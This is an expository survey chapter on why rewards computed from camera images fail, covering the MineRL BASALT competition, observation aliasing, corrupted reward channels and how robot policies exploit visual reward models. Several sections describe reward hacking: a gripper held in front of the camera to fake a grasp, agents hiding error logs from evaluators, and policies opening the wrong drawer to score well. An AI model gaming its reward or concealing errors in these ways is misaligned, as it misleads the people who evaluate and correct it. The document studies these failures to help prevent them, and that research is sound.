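Four tasks of this kind made up a public competition set in Minecraft, which Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*:

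- **FindCave:** find a natural cave.
- **MakeWaterfall:** create a waterfall and take a scenic photograph of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent throws a snowball, and its view at that moment counts as the photograph.
- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** build a pen next to a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

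Participants could use any method, including a hand-written reward, but they could not extract extra data from the simulator, because a real-world robot would not have it. Their agents received the player's view and inventory. Human judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that did the task better, and a rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores.

The organisers predicted that rewards for these tasks would be hard to code by hand, and that good performance would require learning from human feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons. They accepted that hand-coding might succeed with enormous effort, but expected learning from demonstrations to be quicker.

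A reward for blue pixels in the waterfall photograph would favour a photograph of a lake, and no count of pixels measures whether the view is beautiful. For the house, a programmer might count right-clicks, since players place blocks with the right mouse button and click it about 180 times per house. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) suggest such counts for monitoring an agent's progress but warn against training on them because agents could easily exploit them.

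#### Engineered and learned entries

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 winner, an agent that learned to navigate by imitating human players and carried out most other subtasks with hand-written scripts. A hand-written controller switched between the learned navigation and the scripts, based partly on what was in view. To detect what was in view, the team labelled 81,888 frames by hand and trained a neural network on them. The labels included "has_cave", "has_animals" and "good_waterfall_view", though the last meant only that water was in view.

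The team then asked seven people to compare this agent with three alternatives. One only imitated the demonstrations, one replaced the learned navigation with random exploration, and the third was a human player. The scores for how well each performed the tasks were:

| Agent | All tasks | Waterfall | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20.3 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
| Engineered, with random exploration | 24.2 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
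| Hybrid | 25.5 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| Human | 32.6 | 24.4 | 39.1 |

The hybrid's lead over the engineered agent is within the margin of error, and so is its lead over humans on the waterfall. Humans' lead on the house is much larger. The engineered agent also used the trained network to recognise what was in view, so the comparison doesn't include a fully hand-coded agent.

The second and third prizes in 2021 went to agents that learned by imitation. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, close enough that a second round of judging could have changed their order. The organisers' imitation agent scored −0.21. The third-placed team had also trained a reward model on preferences it generated automatically to save time, for example by always preferring human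 clips. The model picked the preferred clip in over 80 per cent of pairs but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. No team made much progress on building the house, and even at finding caves the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

In 2022, participants could start from a large model already trained on Minecraft videos. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that GoUp, the most heavily engineered of the top three entries, won by a wide margin. GoUp used the video-trained model to move around, detectors trained on hand-labelled images to find things such as animals and building sites, and scripts for much of the rest. It scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.13 for the runner-up, −1.35 for an agent acting at random, and 2.17 and 2.43 for two expert humans. This puts GoUp a little over halfway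 from random to expert play, but the scores reflect how often judges preferred an agent, not how much of a task it completed.

#### Where agents stood in October 2026

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, tested a new agent called Mirror on the same four tasks. One part of Mirror generates video of what should happen next, having learned from human gameplay and from demonstrations of each task. The other part works out which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. It learned this from five hours of play per task, with no reward function and no record of which keys the human players had pressed. A second version learned from such records. The success rates, in per cent, were:

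| Task | Mirror | Mirror with key records | Best other learned agent | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82 | 91 | 64 | 36 | 95 |
| Waterfall | 36 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 100 |
| Animal pen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 95 |
| House | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 100 |

The test used only 11 worlds, so the difference between 36 and 45 per cent is one run. It covered agents built or adapted for Minecraft and left out the largest general-purpose models. In this test, the learned agents nearly matched people at finding caves but built no pens or houses.

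GoUp's 91 per cent success rate on the house task should be read with caution, because Ryu and colleagues used fixed criteria for success. The judges in 2022 compared videos instead, and gave GoUp's houses a score of 1.11, against about 2.3 for the human experts. A building can meet a list of criteria and still be a worse answer to "build a house in the style of the village".

The organisers' prediction about rewards has held up so far, since none of the prize-winning agents in either retrospective learned from a hand-written reward. This is weaker evidence than a series of failed attempts would be, because the winning teams chose other methods and training was limited to four days for all four tasks. The organisers' doubts about hand-coding in general look less sound, because a heavily scripted agent won in 2022 and was still the only one to build a house or a pen in the 2026 comparison.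 But its programmers wrote out what to do and relied on trained networks to recognise an animal or a good place for a fence.

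## When one image fits many situations

A better vision system would fix most of the problems with hand-written pixel tests, but it would not help when two different situations produce the same image, because the image lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

### Identical images, identical rewards

Let O(s) be the image that the camera produces in state s, and let r be a reward function that receives only that image. The agent's reward in state s is then r(O(s)), and for any two states that look alike:

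if O(s₁) = O(s₂), then r(O(s₁)) = r(O(s₂))

This holds for every r, whether a person wrote it or a neural network learned it. If the true reward is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, r must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, and it can't rank one state above the other.

*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) includes a simple example of the problem, a simulated shell game. A red ball is visible on a table for steps 0 to 4. At step 5, three identical mugs cover the ball and the two empty positions, and the robot must then touch the mug with the ball under it. Touching a mug doesn't reveal what it covers. From step 5 on, three different states produce the same image, so a reward based only on the current image has to give the same amount for touching the left mug wherever the ball is. If the ball is equally likely to be in each position, a robot trained on that reward will find it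 a third of the time. A newer version of the task, in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), rewards the robot for approaching the correct mug, which is possible because the simulator stores the ball's position.

### Blue blocks and blue paint

Two states that look the same cause no problem if the agent can only reach the good one. In the blog post *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Turner (2019) argues that whether a reward on images works depends on what the agent can do. Turner imagines a reward function with no recognition problems, which rates each camera image as a wise and moral person would after long thought. Even this person couldn't say whether a completely black image is good or bad without knowing what else is happening. Similarly, an image of people dying might be real or a perfect forgery.

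Turner then considers a reward for blue pixels. It seems to encourage the agent to look at blue objects, but an agent that can put a solid blue picture in front of its camera gets more reward by doing so. Turner concludes that alignment is "a property of a reward function in an environment", not of the reward function alone.

Rohin Shah, who later helped propose the BASALT competition, summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter with a different example. Suppose an agent is meant to collect all the blue blocks in a room and is rewarded for having blue in view. This might work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a paintbrush and blue paint.

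Suppose the reward at each step is the share of the image that is blue. Gathering the blocks takes 50 steps, after which they fill a tenth of the view. Painting the opposite wall blue takes 100 steps, after which it fills the whole view. In a run of 200 steps, ignoring any blue seen along the way, gathering the blocks earns 150 × 0.1 = 15 and painting the wall earns 100. With the same reward function but no paint, gathering the blocks would be the better plan. Even then, the camera would have to be out of reach, or the agent could hold a single block against the lens.

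A detector that counted blue blocks instead of blue pixels would ignore the painted wall. It would still count red blocks that the agent had painted blue, since these look just like blocks that were blue to begin with.

Turner's argument has limits, most of which he acknowledges in the post. It concerns a farsighted agent that can work out the best policy, and it probably weakens when the observations are rich. It does not apply if the agent and the reward function can see the full state, because a reward of 1 for the desired action in each state and 0 for any other then makes the desired policy the best one (provided someone knows the desired action in every state). No such reward exists for the shell game's images, because the desired action can differ between situations that produce the same image.

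Turner no longer endorses the post, because he thinks rewards shape what an agent learns and do not specify its goals. His objection applies to the prediction that the agent will find and use the paint, since that prediction assumes training leads to the policy with the highest return. The point about identical images concerns only what a reward function can compute, so the objection doesn't affect it.

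Shah agreed that designers should avoid rewards defined on observations, and saw the argument as a more general form of a familiar worry about wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. But a reward can depend on more than the current image. Shah mentions using a history of observations, as when people judge whole video clips, or the agent's internal reasoning. A commenter on Turner's post suggested computing the reward from the agent's internal model of the world. The reply was that such a model would have to distinguish, for example, real diamonds from everything that resembles them, which may be just as hard.

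### The gripper that seemed to grasp

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind ran into this problem while training agents on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and an object, which looked like a grasp on video.

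The illusion works because a camera image doesn't record depth. A point's position in the image depends on its sideways distance from the camera's line of sight divided by its distance from the camera, so a point 10 centimetres to the left and 100 centimetres away appears in the same place as one 8 centimetres to the left and 80 away. A gripper well in front of an object can therefore cover the same part of the image as one that has closed around the object.

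The two pictures differ slightly, since a gripper at 80 centimetres looks a quarter larger than one at 100, but the evaluators missed such clues. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge and solved the problem for that task. In the notation above, they changed O so that the good and bad states no longer looked alike. Video is not enough by itself, since the evaluators had been watching clips all along.

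*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of evaluators who see only part of what happens. In its main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The agent can hide error messages when it runs the installation. An empty log could therefore mean that the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never tried. The evaluator assigns probability p to the first explanation and 1 − p to the second.

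Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator gives −5 to a visible error, −6 to a hidden one and 0 to not trying. If the evaluator thinks an empty log hides an error with probability p, and otherwise means the agent didn't try, the log scores −6p on average. Hiding an error therefore scores better than showing it whenever p is below 0.83, even though the evaluator disapproves more of hidden errors.

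An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and a distrustful evaluator's feedback leads the agent to produce long, unwanted logs. Lang and colleagues prove that these are the two basic ways to go wrong. Suppose a policy is best according to the feedback but not the true objective. Compared with a truly best policy that the feedback ranks lower, it must either make the evaluator overestimate it more or sacrifice real performance to avoid being underestimated. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

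The obvious remedy is to account for what the evaluator could see. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. It led to the best policy in three of four tests, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The standard method failed in all four. More data can't fix the remaining failure, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases.

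### What extra frames add

A still image also does not show motion. In the game Pong, one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) dealt with this by giving their agent the last four frames together, a method known as frame stacking. If the ball is in column 40 in one frame and column 43 in the next, it is moving right at three pixels per frame. A third frame shows whether it is speeding up.

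Stacking the last few frames is usually enough for simple games. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, found none among 49 Atari games in which the last four frames left out anything the agent needed. So they made a harder version of Pong, in which each frame has a 50 per cent chance of being blank. Measuring the ball's velocity takes at least two visible frames. If each frame blanks independently, a stack of four has fewer than two visible frames 31 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a stack of ten. Their agents learned to play this version from ten stacked frames, or from one frame at a time with a network that carries information forward.

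These agents used the frames to choose actions, while the game supplied the reward. A reward function that reads images also needs multiple frames. The test for a hung cloth, for example, needed them to check that the red pixels had stopped moving.

Stacking separates two states only if their recent images differ. In the shell game, a stack of four frames still includes a view of the ball at step 7 but shows only mugs by step 8. Window size also matters in a task from *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026), where a robot has to press a button a set number of times. The scene can look much the same before and after each press, so the count has to come from memory.

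A longer history does not guarantee the right answer either. *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) tested robot policies that had to lift the cup covering a block. A policy with a fixed window of recent frames lifted an empty cup that happened to be next to its arm. When someone moved the block and hid it again, a policy with the full history lifted the cup at the first hiding place.

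Some facts never appear in any frame. Hausknecht and Stone mention the dealer's hidden cards in blackjack, and the force of a robot's grip is often invisible too. A reward that depends on such facts needs another source of information.

### When the reward itself can be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how much other sources can help. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent receives an observed reward:

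observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

The corruption function C_s can differ from state to state, and in most states it might leave the reward unchanged. The paper's example of a corrupt state is a shower, where water short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The gripper in front of the object is also a corrupt state, since the true reward there is low and the observed reward is high.

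Without further assumptions, no agent can reliably do well. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes, and its sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Two worlds fit these readings:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking cakes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends k of 100 steps in the shower, it earns a true reward of k in world A and 100 − k in world B. A robot that knew which world it was in would earn 100 in either. The uninformed robot therefore earns at least 50 less in one of them.

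Everitt and colleagues prove the general version by pairing every world with a mirror image in this way. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall. They call this unsurprising, because unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. The result is useful mainly because it forces a designer to specify that connection.

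Having only a few corrupt states doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave well. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with as few as two corrupt states in which an agent settles permanently in one of the worst states, even if it treats the observed reward purely as evidence of the true one. The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is there, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reading.

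The problem is easier if the agent can learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. The agent can then work out the true reward of every state if it can check each state's reward from somewhere known to be reliable, such as the laboratory. It can also do so if at most q places give false information and it can check each reward from more than 2q places. With q = 2, five reports are enough, because at least three are correct and agree with one another.

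The same reasoning supports adding cameras, as long as they don't all fail together. Five cameras on one side of a table could all show the gripper covering the object, and the majority would be wrong. A camera on the robot's wrist is more useful because its view is different. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compute rewards from several views because a single camera can miss fine progress visible only from the wrist.

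If no cross-check is available, the agent can pick at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of relying on the single highest reading. Everitt and colleagues tested this method, called quantilisation, on a small grid with one corrupt square, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and up to four good squares worth 0.9 each. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. With four good squares, it averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01, while the best quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.77. The method needs good states to outnumber corrupt ones, and with only one good square, the quantilising agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold.

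All these results assume that the agent knows exactly which state it is in, even when its reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the state is also hidden, as it often is for a robot with only a camera.

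## Visual reward models and how policies exploit them

A visual reward model is a neural network that turns images or video, often together with an instruction, into a reward. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and training on many images adjusts these computations until the later layers respond to shapes and objects instead of the brightness of single pixels. The network then describes the scene with perhaps a few hundred numbers, called features. A short formula using these features can often recognise a stacked block or an open drawer.

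The designer no longer has to describe a drawer in code. But nobody knows exactly which properties of an image the features capture, and reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the designer never thought to rule out.

### Learning success from labelled examples

The simplest design is a success classifier. The designer collects images of finished and unfinished attempts, labels them 1 or 0, and trains a network to output the probability p that an image shows a success. The training loss is −log p for a success and −log(1 − p) for a failure, so the loss on a real success is 0.11 if the network outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. During reinforcement learning, the reward is p itself, or 1 if p exceeds a threshold.

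In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite rewards of this kind going back to 2018 and build a small one for a robot that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The robot's vision network converts its two camera views into 128 features. The reward comes from a classifier that takes the average features from the end of an attempt and their difference from the features at the start. It multiplies each of these 256 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Labels for 384 attempts, 91 of them successful, were enough to set the weights.

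Training on this classifier's output raised the robot's success rate by 15.8 percentage points and did not make it open the wrong drawer more often. However, the classifier only works for one task. Its labels came from a simulator that could measure the drawers. Many of the labelled attempts came from policies already trained on earlier rewards, so the examples included the sort of mistakes that training produces.

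### Matching an image to a sentence

A designer can avoid labelling examples for every task by using a network trained on pictures and their captions. One part of the network turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another part turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and moves mismatched ones apart. The reward is the cosine similarity between the camera image's vector v and the instruction's vector w:

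similarity = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. VLM-RM (2023) computed rewards this way, and RoboCLIP (2023) could also compare the robot's video with a video of a demonstration, as Gumbsch and colleagues describe.

The method requires no examples of the task, but the similarity can favour the wrong outcome. Luo and colleagues tested a network of this type, called LIV, on the instruction to place a bright red cube on a wooden block when there was also a blue cube on the table. The policy could only choose among 24 preset variations of its behaviour. In one of their runs, the results over 64 attempts were:

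| Policy | Mean similarity | Red cube stacked | Only blue cube stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.1700 | 20 | 21 |
| Trained on the true outcome | −0.1784 | 63 | 0 |
| Trained on LIV | −0.1631 | 6 | 46 |

The policy that nearly always succeeded had the lowest similarity. On a scale from −1 to 1, it scored only 0.015 below the policy that usually stacked the wrong cube. All four runs with the blue cube showed the same pattern. The problem did not appear when the other cube was nearly red, or in six runs on the drawer task, so the errors depend on details of the scene that a designer would struggle to guess.

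### Scoring video of a robot

A more recent design starts with a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of images and text that can answer questions about pictures. SuccessVQA (2023) asked such a model whether a robot had succeeded. GVL (2024) shuffled the frames of a video and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each one, so that the model had to judge what the frame showed instead of assuming that later frames meant more progress. Newer systems use a model trained further on robot videos, so that it can rate an attempt at any instruction.

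*RoboReward*, from January 2026, takes an instruction and a video of a whole attempt and outputs a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so the main difficulty was finding failures to learn from. The researchers made failures out of successes by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction was to do that, a partial success if it was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. They also cut videos off early. Together with real attempts scored by people, this produced 45,072 training examples.

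On 2,831 test examples checked by people, the larger of the two RoboReward models was off by 0.67 points on average. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-5 mini from 2025, was off by 0.69. Without the artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

The scores also worked as rewards on a real robot. Training on them raised the success rate from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer. When a person judged each attempt instead, the rates reached 75 and 90 per cent. In separate simulations, *RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on unseen videos and the success of policies trained on it. It concludes that this accuracy is a good predictor of how useful a reward model will be. But when Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward's model on four simulated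 tasks, the policies learned almost nothing.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. The model receives an instruction and eight video frames, and for each frame it estimates progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability of success. In a successful demonstration, the target for progress is the share of the video that has passed, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. A failed attempt has no such target, because the robot might get most of the way and then drop the object. To learn from failures as well, the model was trained to choose which of two videos follows the instruction better. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task, some show two different tasks, and some combine a video with a version of it that runs partly backwards.

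The comparisons made a large difference. Liang and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in 976 videos from new settings. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The better RoboReward model scored 0.50.

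On a real robot, training with Robometer increased success at one task from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes, while training with the smaller RoboReward model reached 55 per cent. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer had the same weakness. In *CriticHack*, from October 2026, Luo and colleagues told a simulated robot to "open the middle drawer" when the drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. It was a wrong-object failure if it did not succeed and the upper drawer opened by more than a further 20 millimetres. The simulator measured both drawers, so the results do not depend on any reward model's scores.

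The initial policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 5,040 attempts per run, paying a reward at the end of each attempt. In the main experiment this was Robometer's probability of success at the last frame. In the control, it was how far the middle drawer had really opened. The changes in percentage points were:

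| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95 per cent interval for the last figure is −2.0 to 5.2, so the control shows no clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. Both outcomes increased in all five runs behind the first row. Those runs used the same task, starting policy and training method as the control, which leaves the reward as the cause.

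The published recipe combines progress estimates with a rule that ends an attempt when the probability of success exceeds 0.6. In another set of drawer attempts, this rule would have accepted 73 per cent of the successes and 89 per cent of the wrong-object failures.

The effect carried over to a physical robot arm and a cabinet built to match the simulation. Without further training, Luo and colleagues ran 120 attempts with the initial policy and 120 with each group of trained policies. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 per cent to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0 per cent after training on the true drawer opening. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with the true drawer opening, so someone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer was working.

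To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with different instructions. Videos of the robot opening the middle drawer scored 0.01 on average under "pick up the cup", so the model does distinguish opening from picking up. But under "open the top drawer", the same videos scored 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for videos of the robot opening the top drawer. Naming a specific drawer in the instruction had little useful effect. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on more videos in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

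### How an accuracy of 0.850 hid the error

A standard measure of a reward model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1 and random scores get 0.5. Robometer appeared to do well on the initial policy's attempts, with an AUROC of 0.850.

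Those attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, most of which made little progress. The AUROC compares every success with every failure, so it is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

AUROC = λ × AUROC(wrong object) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures)

The weight λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, 72 ÷ 424 = 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures, barely better than chance:

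0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The overall AUROC would have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success. Something close to this happened with a different starting policy and its trained versions, where the AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 against wrong-object failures. Average accuracy may still predict average usefulness, as *RoboReward* found, but it is a poor guide to a rare failure that training can make common.

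### Why both outcomes became more frequent

Many training methods limit how far a policy can move from its starting point. A common way to express this is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy and π the new one. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to trajectories, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one trajectory to another brings no gain. This requires r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) to be the same for every trajectory τ, which gives

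π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β)

The new policy's probability of each behaviour is thus the old policy's probability times the exponential of that behaviour's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a simplified calculation with the drawers, suppose β is 0.5 and each attempt scores the average for its type. The averages for successes and wrong-object failures come from Luo and colleagues, and the average for other failures follows from their overall mean of 0.32.

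| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | e^(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Successes score slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but both become more common because they score far above the failures that make up most of the robot's behaviour. With a large penalty, an outcome's share grows if and only if its mean score is above the mean score of the rest of the robot's behaviour. A wrong-object failure can therefore become more common without outscoring a success.

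With a smaller penalty, the highest scores matter most. In one experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 preset variations. Heavy optimisation of Robometer's score increased wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and cut successes from 12 to 4. This is the more familiar form of reward hacking, in which performance on the true objective visibly drops.

The formula approximated the effects of training fairly well, although it only redistributes existing behaviour and training can also create new behaviour. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 initial attempts, choosing β to match the increase in reward that training had achieved. This gave rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, compared with measured averages of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs.

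### Predicting the failure in advance

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could apply it before training. They used it to make predictions for a robot that had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block when another cube was nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one.

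Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the lower position, regardless of which of the two similar cubes was there. With the correct cube in the upper position and a nearly red one in the lower, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, and training raised them from 20 to 69 per cent. When they swapped the cubes, they predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero while success reached 88 per cent.

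In the swapped arrangement, Robometer's preference for a position happened to favour the correct cube, so a designer who had tested only that arrangement might have concluded that Robometer could tell the cubes apart.

In a third experiment, Luo and colleagues put the correct cube back in the upper position but trained on both a nearly red and a blue alternative. With the blue cube, the scores depended more on which cube the robot stacked, and the average over both cases favoured the correct cube's position. They again predicted no increase in wrong stacks, and wrong stacks disappeared.

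The same check predicted correctly in all nine of their main studies, although they made two of those predictions after training. Someone must label 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run, and the designer must know which kind of failure to look for. The studies covered two tasks, so they do not show how well the check works with less obvious mistakes.

### Putting the other objects back

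In wrong-object failures, the policy gets reward for moving something that the instruction doesn't mention. Luo and colleagues removed that source of reward by changing the video before Robometer scored it. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new video showed that drawer as it was at the start.

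The average score for wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Training on the altered video raised success by 14.1 points. It also raised wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, with an interval that included zero. These results were similar to those from training on the true drawer opening. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell from 20 per cent to none and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical robot, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of attempts.

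Rendering the video again without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, did not help either. The initial policy had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes at the drawer task, and training on this rule reduced the number of successes to 25.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it does need a list of the objects the instruction names and a model of the scene that can move objects and render a convincing image. A robot learning in a real kitchen usually has neither. In these experiments the simulator could also measure success directly, and a reward based on that measurement worked just as well. The method would be most useful where a simulator exists but a test for success is hard to write.

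### Tuned prompts and tracked points

A designer without a simulator can try to improve the reward model's instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues found that an untuned vision-language model often labelled attempts successful too early, for example as soon as the robot picked up an object it was meant to put somewhere else. In one task, the predicted reward rose throughout training but the robot never succeeded.

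Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few demonstrations and cuts each one off at every possible point, with a label for whether the task is complete by then. One model judges these clips, and a second model looks at the mistakes and rewrites the instruction. The search keeps a new instruction if it improves the following score:

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

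On the can-moving task, tuning reduced the false positive rate from 26.1 per cent to zero, but it also reduced the share of real successes accepted from 100 to 68.8 per cent. This can be worthwhile when a policy rarely succeeds. If the same rates held for a policy that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 attempts would produce 50 correct rewards and 248 false ones before tuning, and 34 correct rewards and no false ones afterwards.

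Because the score gives heavy weight to rejecting failures, an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.000, only slightly below the tuned instruction's score of about 1.007. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search ten times and keep the best result. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the tuned instruction worked about as well as a manually defined test of success. But the failures used for tuning are all unfinished versions of correct attempts. None shows the robot completing the right action on the wrong object, so the method has no direct way to learn to reject the failures in *CriticHack*.

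*Beyond Pixels* instead bases the reward on features that stay the same when the scene looks different. A person or an object detector marks the gripper, the object and the target in a reference image. Software then finds these regions in each new scene, tracks points on them in three dimensions and expresses their positions relative to the object. A language model writes a short program that estimates progress from these positions, and a numerical search sets the program's thresholds using five demonstrations.

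This made the reward less sensitive to appearance. For a box-opening task, the researchers moved the camera by nearly 45 degrees and trained a new policy for half an hour with the old reward. The robot succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 with an earlier video-based reward model. With two unfamiliar boxes, it succeeded 18 and 17 times, while the earlier model produced no successes. The written program also mattered. A neural network given the same tracked points followed the progress of successful demonstrations slightly better but was worse at ranking successes above failures.

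*Beyond Pixels* uses the progress estimate as the potential in potential-based shaping and claims that this eliminates reward hacking by construction. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) shape rewards in the same way, using a network that takes camera images as input, but say the guarantee does not apply because an image shows only part of the state. This objection seems too broad, because the shaping rewards still cancel if the potential is zero at the end of the run, whatever the potentials are based on. A partial view does make the guidance less accurate, though.

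A more serious gap in the claim in *Beyond Pixels* is that shaping does not correct the success signal it is added to. On a real robot, that signal may come from a classifier that accepts the wrong drawer. Marking the correct drawer in a reference image might help, provided the software doesn't confuse it with the one above. The paper's ranking tests don't show whether it would, because they compare only successful, partly successful and random attempts, not attempts on the wrong object.

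## Behaviours that no one-step reward can express

Even if the reward function receives the exact state at each step instead of an image, a Markov reward cannot express some tasks, because it scores each step without any record of what came before.

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the opposite assumption. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and what information the signal can use.

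### Three meanings of "task"

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Together, the rewards express a preference for some policies over others, and two different reward functions can express the same preference. So we have to define a task without mentioning rewards to find out whether a reward function can express it.

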